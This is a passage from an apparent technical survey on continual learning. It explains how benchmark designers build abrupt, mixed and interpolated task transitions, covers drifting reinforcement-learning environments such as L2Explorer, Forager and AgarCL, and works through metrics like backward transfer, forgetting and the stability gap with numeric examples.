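The centre $\mu_k$ is the middle of the stretch that task $k$ would occupy if the tasks followed one another without overlapping. A larger $\sigma$ makes the tasks overlap more. *Online Boundary-Free Continual Learning by Scheduled Data Prior* (Koh et al., 2023) had already tested image classifiers on a "Gaussian data stream" and on a version in which the data recur periodically.

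The formula is easier to interpret for two neighbouring tasks whose centres are $d$ batches apart. Dividing the new task's weight by the old one's cancels the sum and most of the squares, which leaves $\exp(d(t-m)/\sigma^2)$, where $m$ is the point halfway between the centres. The new task's share of the two is therefore

$$\frac{a_{new}}{a_{old} + a_{new}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(t-m)/s}}, \qquad s = \frac{\sigma^2}{d}$$

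This is a logistic curve, an S-shaped rise from 0 to 1, and its scale $s$ sets how long the change takes. The share goes from 10% to 90% in about $4.4s$ batches. If the centres are 100 batches apart, the schedule looks like this for tasks in the middle of a long stream:

| $\sigma$ | Scale $s$, in batches | Batches from 10% to 90% | Highest weight a task reaches | Overlap index, threshold 0.9 | Overlap index, threshold 0.6 |
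|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 100% | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 9 | 40 | 99% | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 25 | 110 | 79% | 1.00 | 0.23 |

Doubling $\sigma$ makes the transition four times as wide, so $\sigma$ is not the transition width. At $\sigma = 50$, the learner never has a period with only one task, because there is no gap between one transition and the next.

The *overlap index* is Sun and colleagues' measure of how mixed a stream is. It is the fraction of steps at which no task's weight reaches a threshold $\tau$:

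$$O = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\left[\max_k a_k(t) < \tau\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, and $T$ is now the number of batches. The last two columns of the table show how much the result depends on the threshold. Sun and colleagues don't give theirs, but their figures are still useful for comparing their own streams. A $\sigma$ of 20 gives an index of 0.92 on CoraFull, a set of scientific papers, but only 0.11 on RomanEmpire, the words of a Wikipedia article. CoraFull has 35 tasks averaging about 570 items, while RomanEmpire has 9 averaging about 2,500, so RomanEmpire's centres are much further apart. Sun and colleagues describe all the streams in their main experiments as high-overlap, but the one built from RomanEmpire has an index of 0.31.

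*New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (2021) uses a simpler measure, the average number of different classes in a batch. It equals 1 when the classes arrive one after another and is highest when the data are fully shuffled. Neither measure distinguishes a slow transition from a constant background of old examples. With $p$ at 30% and twenty equal tasks, global mixing never gives a task a weight above 0.715, so its overlap index at a threshold of 0.9 is 1, even though every switch in the stream is abrupt.

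Differences in task size can also shift the point where one task gives way to the next. Suppose a stream has just two tasks, with enough data for 100 and 300 batches. Their centres are at batches 50 and 250, so their weights are equal at batch 150 rather than at batch 100, where the first task would normally run out. The stream therefore draws about 150 batches from the small task, repeating many of its examples, and leaves about 50 batches' worth of the large task unused. Lowering $\sigma$ sharpens the switch but doesn't move it back to batch 100.

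The designer also has to turn the weights into whole numbers of examples. With a batch of $B$ items, DRIFT first gives each task $\lfloor a_k(t) B \rfloor$ of them, rounding down, then gives the remaining places to the tasks that lost most in the rounding. In a batch of ten, three tasks with weights of 0.62, 0.35 and 0.03 get 6, 4 and 0 items. With two tasks, the new one doesn't appear until its weight passes 5%, which happens about 26 batches before the halfway point in the middle row of the table. The linear ramp has no such cut-off because it draws every image separately at random, so a few new digits can appear as soon as the ramp begins. Sun and colleagues reran one of their tests with batches of 20, which follow the intended weights more closely. Accuracy rose for every method, so results on a Gaussian test depend partly on the batch size.

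### Moving the task itself

Liu and Mou built both kinds of gradual transition from the same tasks. In one of their tests, every image gets a new random label at each task change. To interpolate, they fade out the old label and then fade in the new one. As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the target for an image is

$$y^{(\alpha)} = \begin{cases} (1-2\alpha)\, y_{old} + 2\alpha\, u & 0 \le \alpha \le \tfrac12 \\ (2\alpha - 1)\, y_{new} + (2 - 2\alpha)\, u & \tfrac12 \le \alpha \le 1 \end{cases}$$

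where $y_{old}$ and $y_{new}$ put all the probability on one class and $u$ spreads it equally over all of them. Take an image whose label changes from 3 to 7, with ten classes. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the target is 55% for class 3 and 5% for each of the others. At the midpoint it is 10% for every class, whatever the image shows, and at $\alpha = 0.75$ it is 55% for class 7.

When the task change shuffles the pixels instead, they average the two shuffled versions of each image and keep the label:

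$$x^{(\alpha)} = (1-\alpha)\, x_{old} + \alpha\, x_{new}$$

When $\alpha$ is 0.3, a pixel with a brightness of 200 in the old version and 0 in the new one has a brightness of 140. Ramasesh and colleagues used a similar blend to set the distance between two tasks, but they switched to the blended task abruptly, whereas Liu and Mou pass through all the blends in order.

Their third method, task sampling, mixes two datasets of $M$ examples each into one with $\lceil(1-\alpha)M\rceil$ old examples and $\lfloor\alpha M\rfloor$ new ones. Their MNIST test uses 5,120 images, so at $\alpha = 0.02$ the learner trains on 5,018 old examples and 102 new ones. All three methods raise $\alpha$ by a constant amount at each step, with 50 intermediate steps per transition. Each transition is therefore a series of small abrupt switches, and Liu and Mou report that finer steps preserve more of the ability to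 learn.

Interpolation requires pairing every example in the old task with one in the new task. Two shufflings of the same photograph pair naturally, but a photograph of a dog has no obvious counterpart among photographs of aeroplanes. Liu and Mou introduced task sampling for such cases. In a simulator, the designer can often avoid the pairing problem by directly adjusting a setting such as friction.

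Blending the old and new labels directly would give the same loss, on average, as mixing. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_i y_i \log p_i$, where $y_i$ is the target for class $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives it. This loss is linear in the targets, so with a direct blend, $(1-\alpha)y_{old} + \alpha y_{new}$, it would equal $(1-\alpha)$ times the loss on the old label plus $\alpha$ times the loss on the new one. Fading the labels to equal probabilities first removes the old label before the new one has any influence.

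### How mixing and interpolation affect the learner

The stride example shows when the choice matters. Suppose the best stride shortens in proportion to friction, from 5 on the dry floor to 2 on ice. When the floor is a fraction $a$ of the way to ice, the loss is $(w - (5-3a))^2$. If the robot instead meets real ice a fraction $a$ of the time and the dry floor otherwise, its average loss is

$$(1-a)(w-5)^2 + a(w-2)^2 = (w - (5-3a))^2 + 9a(1-a)$$

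The last term doesn't depend on the stride, so the average gradients are identical and both robots are pulled towards the same stride. Halfway through, that stride is 3.5, which is perfect for a half-slippery floor but gives a loss of 2.25 on both the dry floor and the ice. Training can't remove this loss while the robot has a single stride for both floors.

With mixing, a robot that can sense friction can learn a stride of 5 for the dry floor and 2 for ice, because both floors keep appearing and training corrects mistakes on either. Sun and colleagues call this replay within the stream implicit rehearsal. With interpolation, the fully dry floor never comes back after the first day, so nothing in the stream corrects the dry-floor stride if later training spoils it. In exchange, the robot practices on every friction between dry and ice.

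Mixing replays the old task only during the transition. Once the old task's weight reaches zero, a robot trained by mixing can forget the dry floor like any other, though it has had less time to do so. On day 31, the robot whose floor was chosen at random each day last walked on the dry floor six or seven days earlier on average, compared with one day earlier in the overnight test and 30 in the month-long one. A researcher who tests all three on the dry floor that day is therefore comparing different amounts of time away from it as well as different kinds of change.

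Mixing is also gradual only on average. The first icy day is as slippery as the last, so the robot faces the full change at once and then goes back to the dry floor. With interpolation, the floor never changes by more than 0.025 from one day to the next.

### "Gradual" and "incremental" drift

Researchers who study data streams had names for these transitions before continual learning tests used them. They call a change in the data *concept drift*. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Zliobaite and colleagues, 2014) defines a "concept" as the joint distribution of inputs and labels. "Gradual" drift usually means mixing, and "incremental" drift usually means interpolation. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) both use the words this way. The 2026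 paper also defines the width of a drift as the distance from its first example to its last. In "class-incremental learning", "incremental" instead refers to adding new classes.

*Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) distinguishes incremental drift, in which the parameters that define the concept change a little at each step, from gradual drift, in which the two concepts stay fixed and only the probability of drawing from the new one changes. Neither kind of drift has to be smooth or move steadily in one direction.

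Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, use the same words differently, which makes it risky to compare papers by their labels:

| Transition | Common name | Webb and colleagues' name |
|---|---|---|
| One step | Abrupt or sudden | Abrupt, which also covers any change shorter than a chosen limit |
| Mixing | Gradual | Probabilistic |
| Interpolation | Incremental | No name of its own |

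They call drift "gradual" if the distribution never changes by more than a set amount within a set time, and "incremental" if it always moves away from the old concept and towards the new one. Mixing and interpolation can each produce drift that is gradual, incremental or both. Their example of incremental drift is credit-card fraud that changes as customers receive cards with chips. This example is also a mixture, since old and new cards are in use at the same time.

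Whether a change is gradual in their sense depends on the distance measure. Their case study uses the Hellinger distance, which compares the probability of each outcome without accounting for how close the outcomes are to one another. If every floor has a friction of exactly 0.8 one day and 0.775 the next, the two distributions share no outcomes, so the month-long test changes by the maximum Hellinger distance of 1 every night. The Wasserstein distance does account for how close the outcomes are, and by that measure each change is only 0.025. The version with a random daily choice changes in small steps by either measure.

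Webb and colleagues also distinguish a drift's magnitude, which is the distance between its start and end, from its path length, which is the total distance it covers. Liu and Mou's fading labels have a long path. If distance is measured by how much probability has to move between classes, an old label and a different new one are 1 apart. With ten classes, a label moves 0.9 to reach equal probabilities and another 0.9 to reach the new label, for a path length of 1.8. The path is just as long for an image that keeps its label.

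Webb and colleagues generated artificial streams so that they could control the size of the drift exactly. Each example had five attributes with three possible values each, which makes 243 combinations, and every combination belonged to one of three classes. After 100,000 examples, they changed the classes of some combinations in a single step. The proportion they changed determined the size of the drift.

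A designer could make the same generator gradual by mixing or interpolation. Mixing would choose between the old and new class assignments at random for each example, with the new one becoming more likely over time. Interpolation would reassign the combinations a few at a time. Halfway through mixing, a reassigned combination would have its old class half the time and its new class the other half, so no classifier could be right about it more than half the time. A drop in accuracy during mixing can therefore come from contradictory labels, even if the learner is adapting as well as possible. Interpolation avoids this problem because each combination has only one correct class at any moment. Streams that mix different pairs of digits also avoid it when the network has to name the digit, because a 2 is labeled 2 whichever pair is being introduced.

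## Building changing environments for agents

The designer of a test can change three main parts of the world in which an agent acts. The *observations* are what the agent perceives, and they change if a robot gets a new camera. The *dynamics* determine what happens after each action, and they change if the floor turns to ice. The *rewards* determine what the agent tries to achieve, and they change if the robot starts earning points for walking quietly instead of fast. All three are harder to control than the examples in a dataset, because the agent's behaviour affects what it experiences and the agent often can't see the change.

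### What the agent does to its own data

A designer can make 30% of a classifier's images come from the new task by putting that share in each batch, but can't set the share directly for an agent, because the agent's actions affect what data it gets. If half of a hall turns to ice overnight, a robot that falls there a few times may learn to stay on the dry half and take only 5% of its later steps on ice, while a robot that keeps exploring may take half of its steps there.

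*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* points out that an agent that explores poorly can also have less evidence to adapt with later. For example, a robot that avoids ice won't discover that the ice has melted.

In *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, Baker, New and colleagues (2023) list further difficulties. Results vary a lot between runs of the same method, reward scales may differ between tasks, and it is hard to design tasks whose relationships are well understood.

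### Why hidden change looks like partial observability

An agent has *partial observability* when its observations leave out part of the world's state. For example, if ice looks the same as dry floor to a robot, it can see the same view and take the same step on two days but get different results. The robot can't tell whether the rules have changed or an unseen property, friction, has a new value. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats hidden changes in reward as a form of partial observability.

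*The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2026) notes that a world with fixed rules can also seem to change if the agent sees only part of it. For example, if a robot walks between dry and icy rooms that look alike, the same step will have different effects from one minute to the next, although no room ever changes.

An agent can adapt to a change it isn't told about by updating its weights or by using its memory of recent steps. A robot with no memory has to adjust its weights each time the floor changes, but one that remembers slipping twice in the last ten steps can infer that it is on ice and shorten its stride without new training. A test with hidden changes therefore measures memory as well as the ability to learn.

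### L2Explorer and its world file

*L2Explorer* (Johnson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes a 3D world in which the designer can precisely control what changes. The agent sees this world in first person and performs tasks such as finding objects or reaching a goal. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built it on the Unity game engine, with funding from a lifelong learning programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. One design requirement was that the designer could control how similar two configurations are, "to allow for abrupt and gradual transitions".

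A single JSON file, a text file of named values, specifies the world. It sets the size of the map, the light intensity, the agent's top speed and reach, and each object's shape, colour, position, way of moving and reward. In Johnson and colleagues' example, the map is 100 by 100, the agent's top speed is 10, and a blue object is worth 100 points. The program can load a new file at every reset, so each *episode*, or attempt at the task, can take place in a different world. To create a variant of a task, the designer replaces some values in its base file with fixed numbers or random draws.

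The same file can produce each kind of transition. To halve the top speed abruptly, the designer changes it from 10 to 5 between two episodes. For interpolation, the designer could lower it by 0.05 at each of 100 resets. For mixing, each reset could use either a file with a speed of 10 or one with a speed of 5, with the second becoming more likely over time.

Johnson and colleagues propose measuring the distance between two tasks from the values that differ between their files. The designer first converts words to numbers, so "green" becomes the red, green and blue values (0, 128, 0). Its straight-line distance from pure blue, (0, 0, 255), is about 285. For positions, the designer can divide the map into squares and compare which squares contain objects in each task.

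They warn that this distance need not predict whether learning one task helps with another. Tasks that look similar to a person may not be similar for a learning algorithm, and similarity may also vary between algorithms. For example, moving a wall slightly could close the only doorway to the goal, while repainting every wall could leave the best route unchanged. Graham's maps had the same problem, since a small shift of the points could change which junctions were connected. Of 100 equal steps in the file, 99 may therefore hardly affect the agent and one may act as an abrupt switch. The values also have different units, so any total distance depends on how the designer weighs a change in light against a change in position.

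A run in L2Explorer consists of learning blocks, in which the agent trains, and evaluation blocks, in which the designer tests the frozen agent. The world may drift during a learning block. In one example, the agent first earns a reward for capturing a blue object. The next variant adds a red object that carries a penalty, another has a green object that earns a reward, and the last combines these two variants under different conditions. Both the observations and the rewards change between variants, so a drop in performance could come from either.

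The 2022 paper gives a sample learning curve for a simple object-finding task, and Johnson and colleagues planned to add standard experiments and results for existing methods. Baker and colleagues later reported results from a team led by Argonne National Laboratory. The team trained an agent on L2Explorer tasks of choosing targets, avoiding obstacles and foraging. On average, learning one task multiplied the agent's score on a task it had not yet trained on by 4.6, and learning a new task multiplied its scores on earlier ones by 2.3. The retention measure, which is negative when an agent forgets, was −4 with a standard deviation of 11, so whether the agent forgot is unclear. The team used a "condensed" schedule, which gives each task one long block, so these results don't test the gradual transitions that L2Explorer was meant to allow. Johns Hopkins APL's *Lifelong Learning Machines* page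 lists L2Explorer among the laboratory's tools and links to its code.

### Benchmarks that switch abruptly

Other 3D benchmarks for agents switch abruptly by design. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning in 3D Non-stationary Environments*, Lomonaco, Culurciello and colleagues (2019) built CRLMaze on ViZDoom, a research platform based on the shooting game Doom. The agent gains 100 points for each column it collects and loses 200 for each lantern it touches. This goal never changes, but the agent trains on three maps in turn, which differ in lighting, wall textures, objects or all three. The maps change abruptly at equally spaced times.

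Changing the light turned out to be one of the hardest changes, though it seems mild. In the darker maps, everything beyond a certain distance is black, so the agent sees less of the maze. A designer who intends to change only how the world looks may therefore also change how much of it the agent can observe.

In *COOM*, a 2023 benchmark that also uses ViZDoom, Tomilin, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between tasks might be gradual, but they "propose to consider learning a sequence of tasks with sudden transitions". The agent trains on each task for 200,000 steps. By default, the program then clears the agent's stored experience, so the procedure requires each task to have a definite end.

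COOM has two main types of task sequence. In one, the agent always has to find and shoot enemies, while the textures, enemy size and height of the agent's viewpoint vary. In the other, the goal changes too, so an agent may have to hunt enemies in one task and hide from them in another. A designer could make the first type gradual by interpolation, for example by enlarging the enemies a little at a time. The second type would need a gradual mix of episodes from both tasks, because there is no obvious halfway point between hunting and hiding.

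Tomilin and colleagues compare COOM with several earlier benchmarks. They criticise L2Explorer (which they call "L2Learner") for having only five tasks in a single environment and no results for existing methods. They also describe Continual World, which puts robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection into a sequence. Like COOM, it switches from one complete task to the next with no intermediate versions.

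### Forager: switching and drifting rewards

Forager is a much simpler world, a grid on which an agent collects mushrooms. The edges of the grid wrap around, so the agent can walk in one direction forever. Long tests take little compute. On a desktop computer, Forager ran at about 160,000 steps per second, compared with 487 for Jelly Bean World, an earlier test with a similar design. Jelly Bean World also uses more memory as the agent explores.

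The designer can change the rewards in two ways. In the abrupt version, the designer replaces one set of rewards with another every $\tau$ steps, without telling the agent the value of $\tau$ or when a swap occurs. In the gradual version, the reward is a function of time. A mushroom might lose value as it rots, or the agent's taste might slowly shift from one type to another.

The designer can also adjust the agent's field of view, which controls how much of the world is hidden. To test this setting alone, Tang and colleagues kept the rewards fixed. Mushrooms worth 30 points grew back slowly on one side of the map, while mushrooms worth 1 or −1 grew back quickly on the other. They trained DQN, a method that learns to predict the future reward from each action. With the widest views, the agent mostly collected the fast-growing mushrooms but crossed over when the 30-point ones had grown back.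 With a view seven squares wide, it rarely crossed, and with three or five it wandered with no apparent aim.

Another test used abrupt switches. At first, purple mushrooms were worth 4 points in the top region and −8 in the bottom one, while yellow mushrooms were worth −2 in the top region and −14 in the bottom one. After the switch, the only good mushrooms were yellow ones in the bottom region. The mushrooms looked the same in both regions, and the agent's narrow view made it hard to tell where it was.

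DQN got slightly worse over many such switches, while PPO, a method that adjusts the policy directly, got much worse. Some techniques for preserving plasticity helped PPO, but it did best with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. With this network, it performed almost as well as a search program that knew the position and value of every mushroom. Its performance fell sharply when Tang and colleagues froze its weights halfway through, which shows that memory did not fully replace learning.

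Their hardest test combines gradual and abrupt change. Each of four regions has its own species of mushroom, and each species has a reward that follows a sum of ten waves:

$$r(t) = \sum_{n=1}^{10}\left[a_n \cos\left(\frac{2\pi n}{T}\left\lfloor \frac{t}{1000}\right\rfloor\right) + b_n \sin\left(\frac{2\pi n}{T}\left\lfloor \frac{t}{1000}\right\rfloor\right)\right]$$

The numbers $a_n$ and $b_n$ are random and tend to be smaller for faster waves. The brackets around $t/1000$ mean rounding down, so the reward stays the same for 1,000 steps at a time. The program then rescales each curve to run from −1 to 1 and subtracts the average reward across the mushrooms, so that at least one species is always worth zero or more.

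The period $T$ is a random whole number from 10 to 1,000, and it determines whether the change is gradual. With only the first cosine wave and $a_1 = 1$, a period of 10 gives a reward of 1 for the first 1,000 steps, then 0.81, 0.31, −0.31, −0.81 and −1. The largest drop, 0.62, is almost a third of the reward's range and happens in one step. If $T$ is 1,000, the same wave never changes by more than about 0.006 at a time.

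The agent's behaviour also triggers abrupt changes. Once it has eaten 10,000 mushrooms of one species, that species goes extinct, and another with a new colour and reward replaces it. An agent that eats mushrooms faster therefore faces more changes. The learning agents didn't get worse over 10 million steps, but none did better than a program that searched within the same narrow view and knew the current rewards.

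### Drifting a hidden parameter

Chua and colleagues change the dynamics instead of the rewards. The probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $p(s' \mid s, a; \omega_t)$, where $\omega_t$ is a parameter the agent can't observe. In their four-room world, $\omega_t$ is the probability of a slip, which ranges from 0 to 0.45. In their simulated walking and running tests, $\omega_t$ is the mass of the agent's body.

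They move this parameter in three ways: with a noisy sine wave, with a version of it that doesn't repeat regularly, and with an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. The last of these is a random walk with a pull towards an average value. In discrete steps, a designer can write it as

$$\omega_{t+1} = \omega_t + \kappa(\mu - \omega_t) + \sigma \xi_t$$

where $\mu$ is the average, $\kappa$ sets the strength of the pull, $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise, and $\xi_t$ is a new draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For illustration, suppose that the average slip probability is 0.20, $\kappa$ is 0.1 and $\sigma$ is 0.02. If the slip probability starts at 0.30 and the first four draws are −0.5, 1.0, −1.5 and 0.5, it changes as follows:

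| Step | Current value | Pull towards 0.20 | Noise | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | −0.010 | −0.010 | 0.280 |
| 2 | 0.280 | −0.008 | +0.020 | 0.292 |
| 3 | 0.292 | −0.009 | −0.030 | 0.253 |
| 4 | 0.253 | −0.005 | +0.010 | 0.258 |

The slip probability starts above its average, and without noise the gap would shrink by a tenth at every step. With noise, the probability goes up in two of the four steps. With these settings, it eventually stays between 0.11 and 0.29 about 95% of the time. The formula can produce negative values, so a designer also has to cut off values outside the allowed range.

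A sine wave gives the agent a different mix of experience from the random process, even over the same range. The wave slows down near its peaks and troughs, so without noise it spends about 41% of its time in the top and bottom tenths of its range, whereas the random process stays mostly near the average. The sine wave also returns to the same values on a regular schedule, so an agent that does well under it may have benefited from remembering earlier conditions, as well as from adapting to slow change.

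Chua and colleagues set three levels of severity for the mass changes, at 25%, 50% and 100% of the largest change the simulator could handle without becoming unstable. The mass changes once every ten episodes. An episode can last up to 10,000 steps and a run lasts 2 million, so if every episode reaches that limit, the agent spends 100,000 steps on each mass and experiences only about 20 masses. The drift looks smooth on a graph of the whole run, but the agent faces a series of small abrupt changes.

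The four-room world also contains larger abrupt changes. The agent earns a point for reaching a green box and loses one for reaching a yellow box, and these rewards swap every 5 million frames. Consolidation did better than resetting in this world, but the result reflects both sudden reversals of the goal and gradual changes in slipping. The tests with changing mass isolate drift better, because the agent's goal stays the same.

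### AgarCL: change without task switches

Mohamed and colleagues object to the common practice of building tests by switching between tasks in a game with separate episodes. They accept that sudden changes happen in the real world. But the switches in these tests don't depend on what the agent does, whereas many real environments change gradually as an agent interacts with them. The tests also keep the resets between episodes, which erase the consequences of earlier actions. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* adds that a reset the agent doesn't know about can make a stable world seem inconsistent, for example when a resource the agent has used up suddenly reappears.

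AgarCL is based on the online game Agar.io. The agent controls a cell that grows by absorbing food pellets and smaller cells while avoiding larger ones. Its speed is $100/\text{mass}^{0.439}$, so a cell slows from about 24 at its starting mass of 25 to 13 at a mass of 100 and 7 at a mass of 400. The view also zooms out as the cell grows. A movement that would have caught a smaller cell early in the game may be too slow later, although no one has switched the task.

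Some changes are still abrupt. If a larger cell absorbs the agent, the agent restarts with a mass of 25, and its speed and view jump back to their starting values. The rest of the world does not reset, so the cell that absorbed the agent keeps the extra mass.

DQN, PPO and a third standard method, SAC, all failed to learn an effective policy in the full game. PPO learned a reasonable one in an easier version with more food. Mohamed and colleagues froze copies of the agent after 32 million and 48 million steps. The copies did well at first, but their performance later collapsed. With four computer-controlled opponents instead of eight, a frozen policy did not decline in this way. Whether the agent needed to keep learning therefore depended on how the world was set up, even though neither version had task switches.

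In AgarCL, the agent's mass and what the other cells are doing change while the rules stay fixed, so an agent with enough memory and experience could in principle learn one policy that covers every situation. In the tests by Chua and colleagues, the designer changes the dynamics directly.

In AgarCL, the designer also can't control the speed of change. An agent that eats quickly soon grows from small to large, while one that keeps dying repeats the early stages. The designer can't give both agents the same transition, or repeat a run with the same change made abruptly. Both are possible when the change is made through a parameter such as friction or body mass.

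## Scoring the learner and keeping the comparison fair

Researchers designed many of the standard scores for abrupt task changes with marked boundaries. Some of these scores are meaningless when the task changes gradually, and several change when the designer only moves the boundaries between tasks. To find out whether abruptness itself makes a difference, a designer needs scores that work for both kinds of change and two tests that differ only in how abruptly the task changes.

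### The scores on one example

Suppose a network learns three tasks in turn, for 1,000 steps each. In each task it has to tell two kinds of picture apart, so guessing gives 50%. The designer tests a frozen copy of the network on all three tasks every 500 steps. These are invented accuracies, in per cent:

| Step | Task in training | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 50 | 50 | 50 |
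| 500 | 1 | 74 | 56 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| 1,500 | 2 | 72 | 84 | 54 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 86 | 90 | 56 |
| 2,500 | 3 | 62 | 78 | 86 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 70 | 84 | 92 |

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed three scores that need only the first row and the rows where a task ends. If $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ at the end of task $i$, $b_j$ is the accuracy on task $j$ before any training, and there are $K$ tasks, then

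$$\text{final average accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R_{K,j}$$

$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\left(R_{K,j} - R_{j,j}\right), \qquad \text{forward transfer} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=2}^{K}\left(R_{j-1,j} - b_j\right)$$

The final average accuracy here is 82%. Backward transfer is −8, because accuracy fell from 80% to 70% on task 1 and from 90% to 84% on task 2 after training on each task ended. Forward transfer is 8, because the network already scored 60% on task 2 and 56% on task 3 before it trained on them.

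Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, instead measure forgetting from the best earlier accuracy:

$$\text{forgetting} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\left(\max_{i<K} R_{i,j} - R_{K,j}\right)$$

Accuracy on task 1 peaked at 86% while the network was learning task 2 and ended 16 points lower. Accuracy on task 2 fell 6 points, so the average loss is 11 points. Backward transfer doesn't capture the rise in task 1 accuracy from 80% to 86% or the later loss of that gain.

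*Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) defines forward transfer differently, comparing the accuracy at the end of each task with that of a separate network trained only on that task. If separate networks reached 92% on task 2 and 95% on task 3, forward transfer would be −2.5 instead of 8. The two results are compatible because the network started each new task with an advantage but ended slightly less accurate than a network trained only on that task. Chaudhry and colleagues' *intransigence* is similar, but their reference network trains on all the tasks so far together.

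The *area under the accuracy curve* is the average accuracy across all tests during the run. At each test, Sun and colleagues average over all the tasks, including those that haven't started, which gives 71.3% from step 500 onwards. *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025) counts only the data seen so far, which gives 79.6%. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* (2023) calls this type of score "average anytime accuracy".

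The choice of average matters when comparing a mixed stream with an abrupt one. If a few pictures from task 3 had appeared just before step 2,000, the seen-so-far average at that step would be 77.3% instead of 88%, even with no change in the network. The average over all tasks avoids this problem, but it gives higher scores to streams that introduce later tasks early.

*Time to recover* is how long the learner takes to regain a chosen level after a change. *Tracking Drift* (2026) uses the level just before the change. At the switch to task 2, accuracy on the current task falls from 80% to 60%, then reaches 84% by the next test, so recovery takes at most 500 steps. At the switch to task 3, it falls from 90% to 56% and passes 90% again within 1,000 steps. If the new task is harder, the learner may never regain the old level, however well it adapts. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework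 for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports the immediate impact separately, which helps to distinguish a large initial drop from a slow recovery.

The *average lifelong error* is the average error on whatever the learner faces next. Lanzillotta and colleagues write it for a run of $T$ steps as

$$\text{average lifelong error} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=1}^{T} \ell_n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{N_k}{T}\, E_k$$

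where $\ell_n$ is the expected error at step $n$, $N_k$ is the duration of task $k$ and $E_k$ is the average error during that task. Joining the tests with straight lines gives average errors of 30.5%, 20.5% and 20% for the three tasks, or 23.7% overall. A network that had completely forgotten task 1 by step 3,000 would get the same score if it did equally well on each current task. Lanzillotta and colleagues split the difference in this error between two learners into the cost of conflicting old knowledge and the cost of learning from scratch.

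### Which scores still make sense under drift

| Score | Value in the example | What it needs if the task changes gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Final average accuracy | 82% | A fixed set of test conditions |
| Backward transfer | −8 | A date when training on each condition ended |
| Forgetting from the best earlier accuracy | 11 | A fixed set of test conditions, tested regularly |
| Forward transfer | 8 | A date before the learner met each condition |
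| Area under the accuracy curve | 71.3% or 79.6% | A fixed set of test conditions, tested regularly |
| Time to recover | 500 and 1,000 steps at most | A start date and a stable world afterwards |
| Average lifelong error | 23.7% | Only the error on current data |

When a floor's friction drifts gradually, the designer can choose a few reference values, such as 0.8, 0.4 and 0.05, and test the robot on all of them throughout. The designer can then compute final accuracy, forgetting and the area under the curve without task boundaries. Sun and colleagues score their gradual streams this way. But the highest of sixty noisy results will usually be further above the true level than the highest of three, so testing more often can increase the measured forgetting. The abrupt and gradual versions of a test therefore need the same number of evaluations.

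*Lifelong Learning using Eigentasks* (2020) computes transfer scores without using task boundaries. It divides the run into periods of fixed length, which may start or end in the middle of a task, and measures backward transfer as the change in loss on previously seen tasks over one period. The designer must still know which task each test example belongs to.

Time to recover is harder to adapt to gradual change. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) defines it as the first time after which the chance of missing a target stays below a chosen limit, and assumes that the world stops changing after the shift. A robot on a floor that gets more slippery every day never has that stable period. *Tracking Drift*'s drop-area ratio is more useful here because it compares the total performance lost to change with the total performance of a matched run in a steady world. A robot that walks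 1,000 metres in the steady run and 850 in the changing one has lost 15%, however the change was spread over time.

Testing only at the end of each task can hide a temporary drop in accuracy. In the example, accuracy on task 1 falls to 62% at step 2,500 before recovering to 70%. To capture such drops, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (*Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, 2022) take the lowest accuracy on each old task after training on it ends, then average these minimums. They trained a network with replay on twenty tasks of small photographs. Its final average accuracy was 32.9%, but the average minimum was 3.6% when they tested every 1,000 updates and 0.5% when they tested after every update. These temporary drops, called the stability gap, are a good reason to test often around a switch.

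De Lange and colleagues also propose *windowed forgetting*, which needs no task boundaries. It is the largest fall in accuracy on each test set within any window of $w$ consecutive tests, averaged over the test sets. With windows of two tests, the example gives falls of 24, 12 and 0, for an average of 12. A short window can understate forgetting when change is gradual. If accuracy falls steadily by one point per test over fifty tests, the largest fall within any ten-test window is only 9 points. A comparison of abrupt and gradual change therefore needs a window at least as long as the longest transition.

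Even with these scores, researchers have no agreed way to measure adaptation to gradual change. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) says the field still lacks metrics for how well a model adapts as its data evolve.

### How the task cut changes the score

A designer can also change the scores in this example without altering the network. Suppose the designer treats tasks 1 and 2 as one task that ends at step 2,000. Accuracy on this combined task is 88% at step 2,000 and 77% at step 3,000, so backward transfer is −11 instead of −8. The final average accuracy rises from 82% to 84.5%, because task 3 now counts for half of it.

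How the data stream is cut into tasks can also change the training. Korte and colleagues predict that a method that never uses the task boundaries will have the same loss on each example under any cut, but different forgetting and transfer scores. EWC updates its penalty at each boundary, so it will end up with different weights under different cuts.

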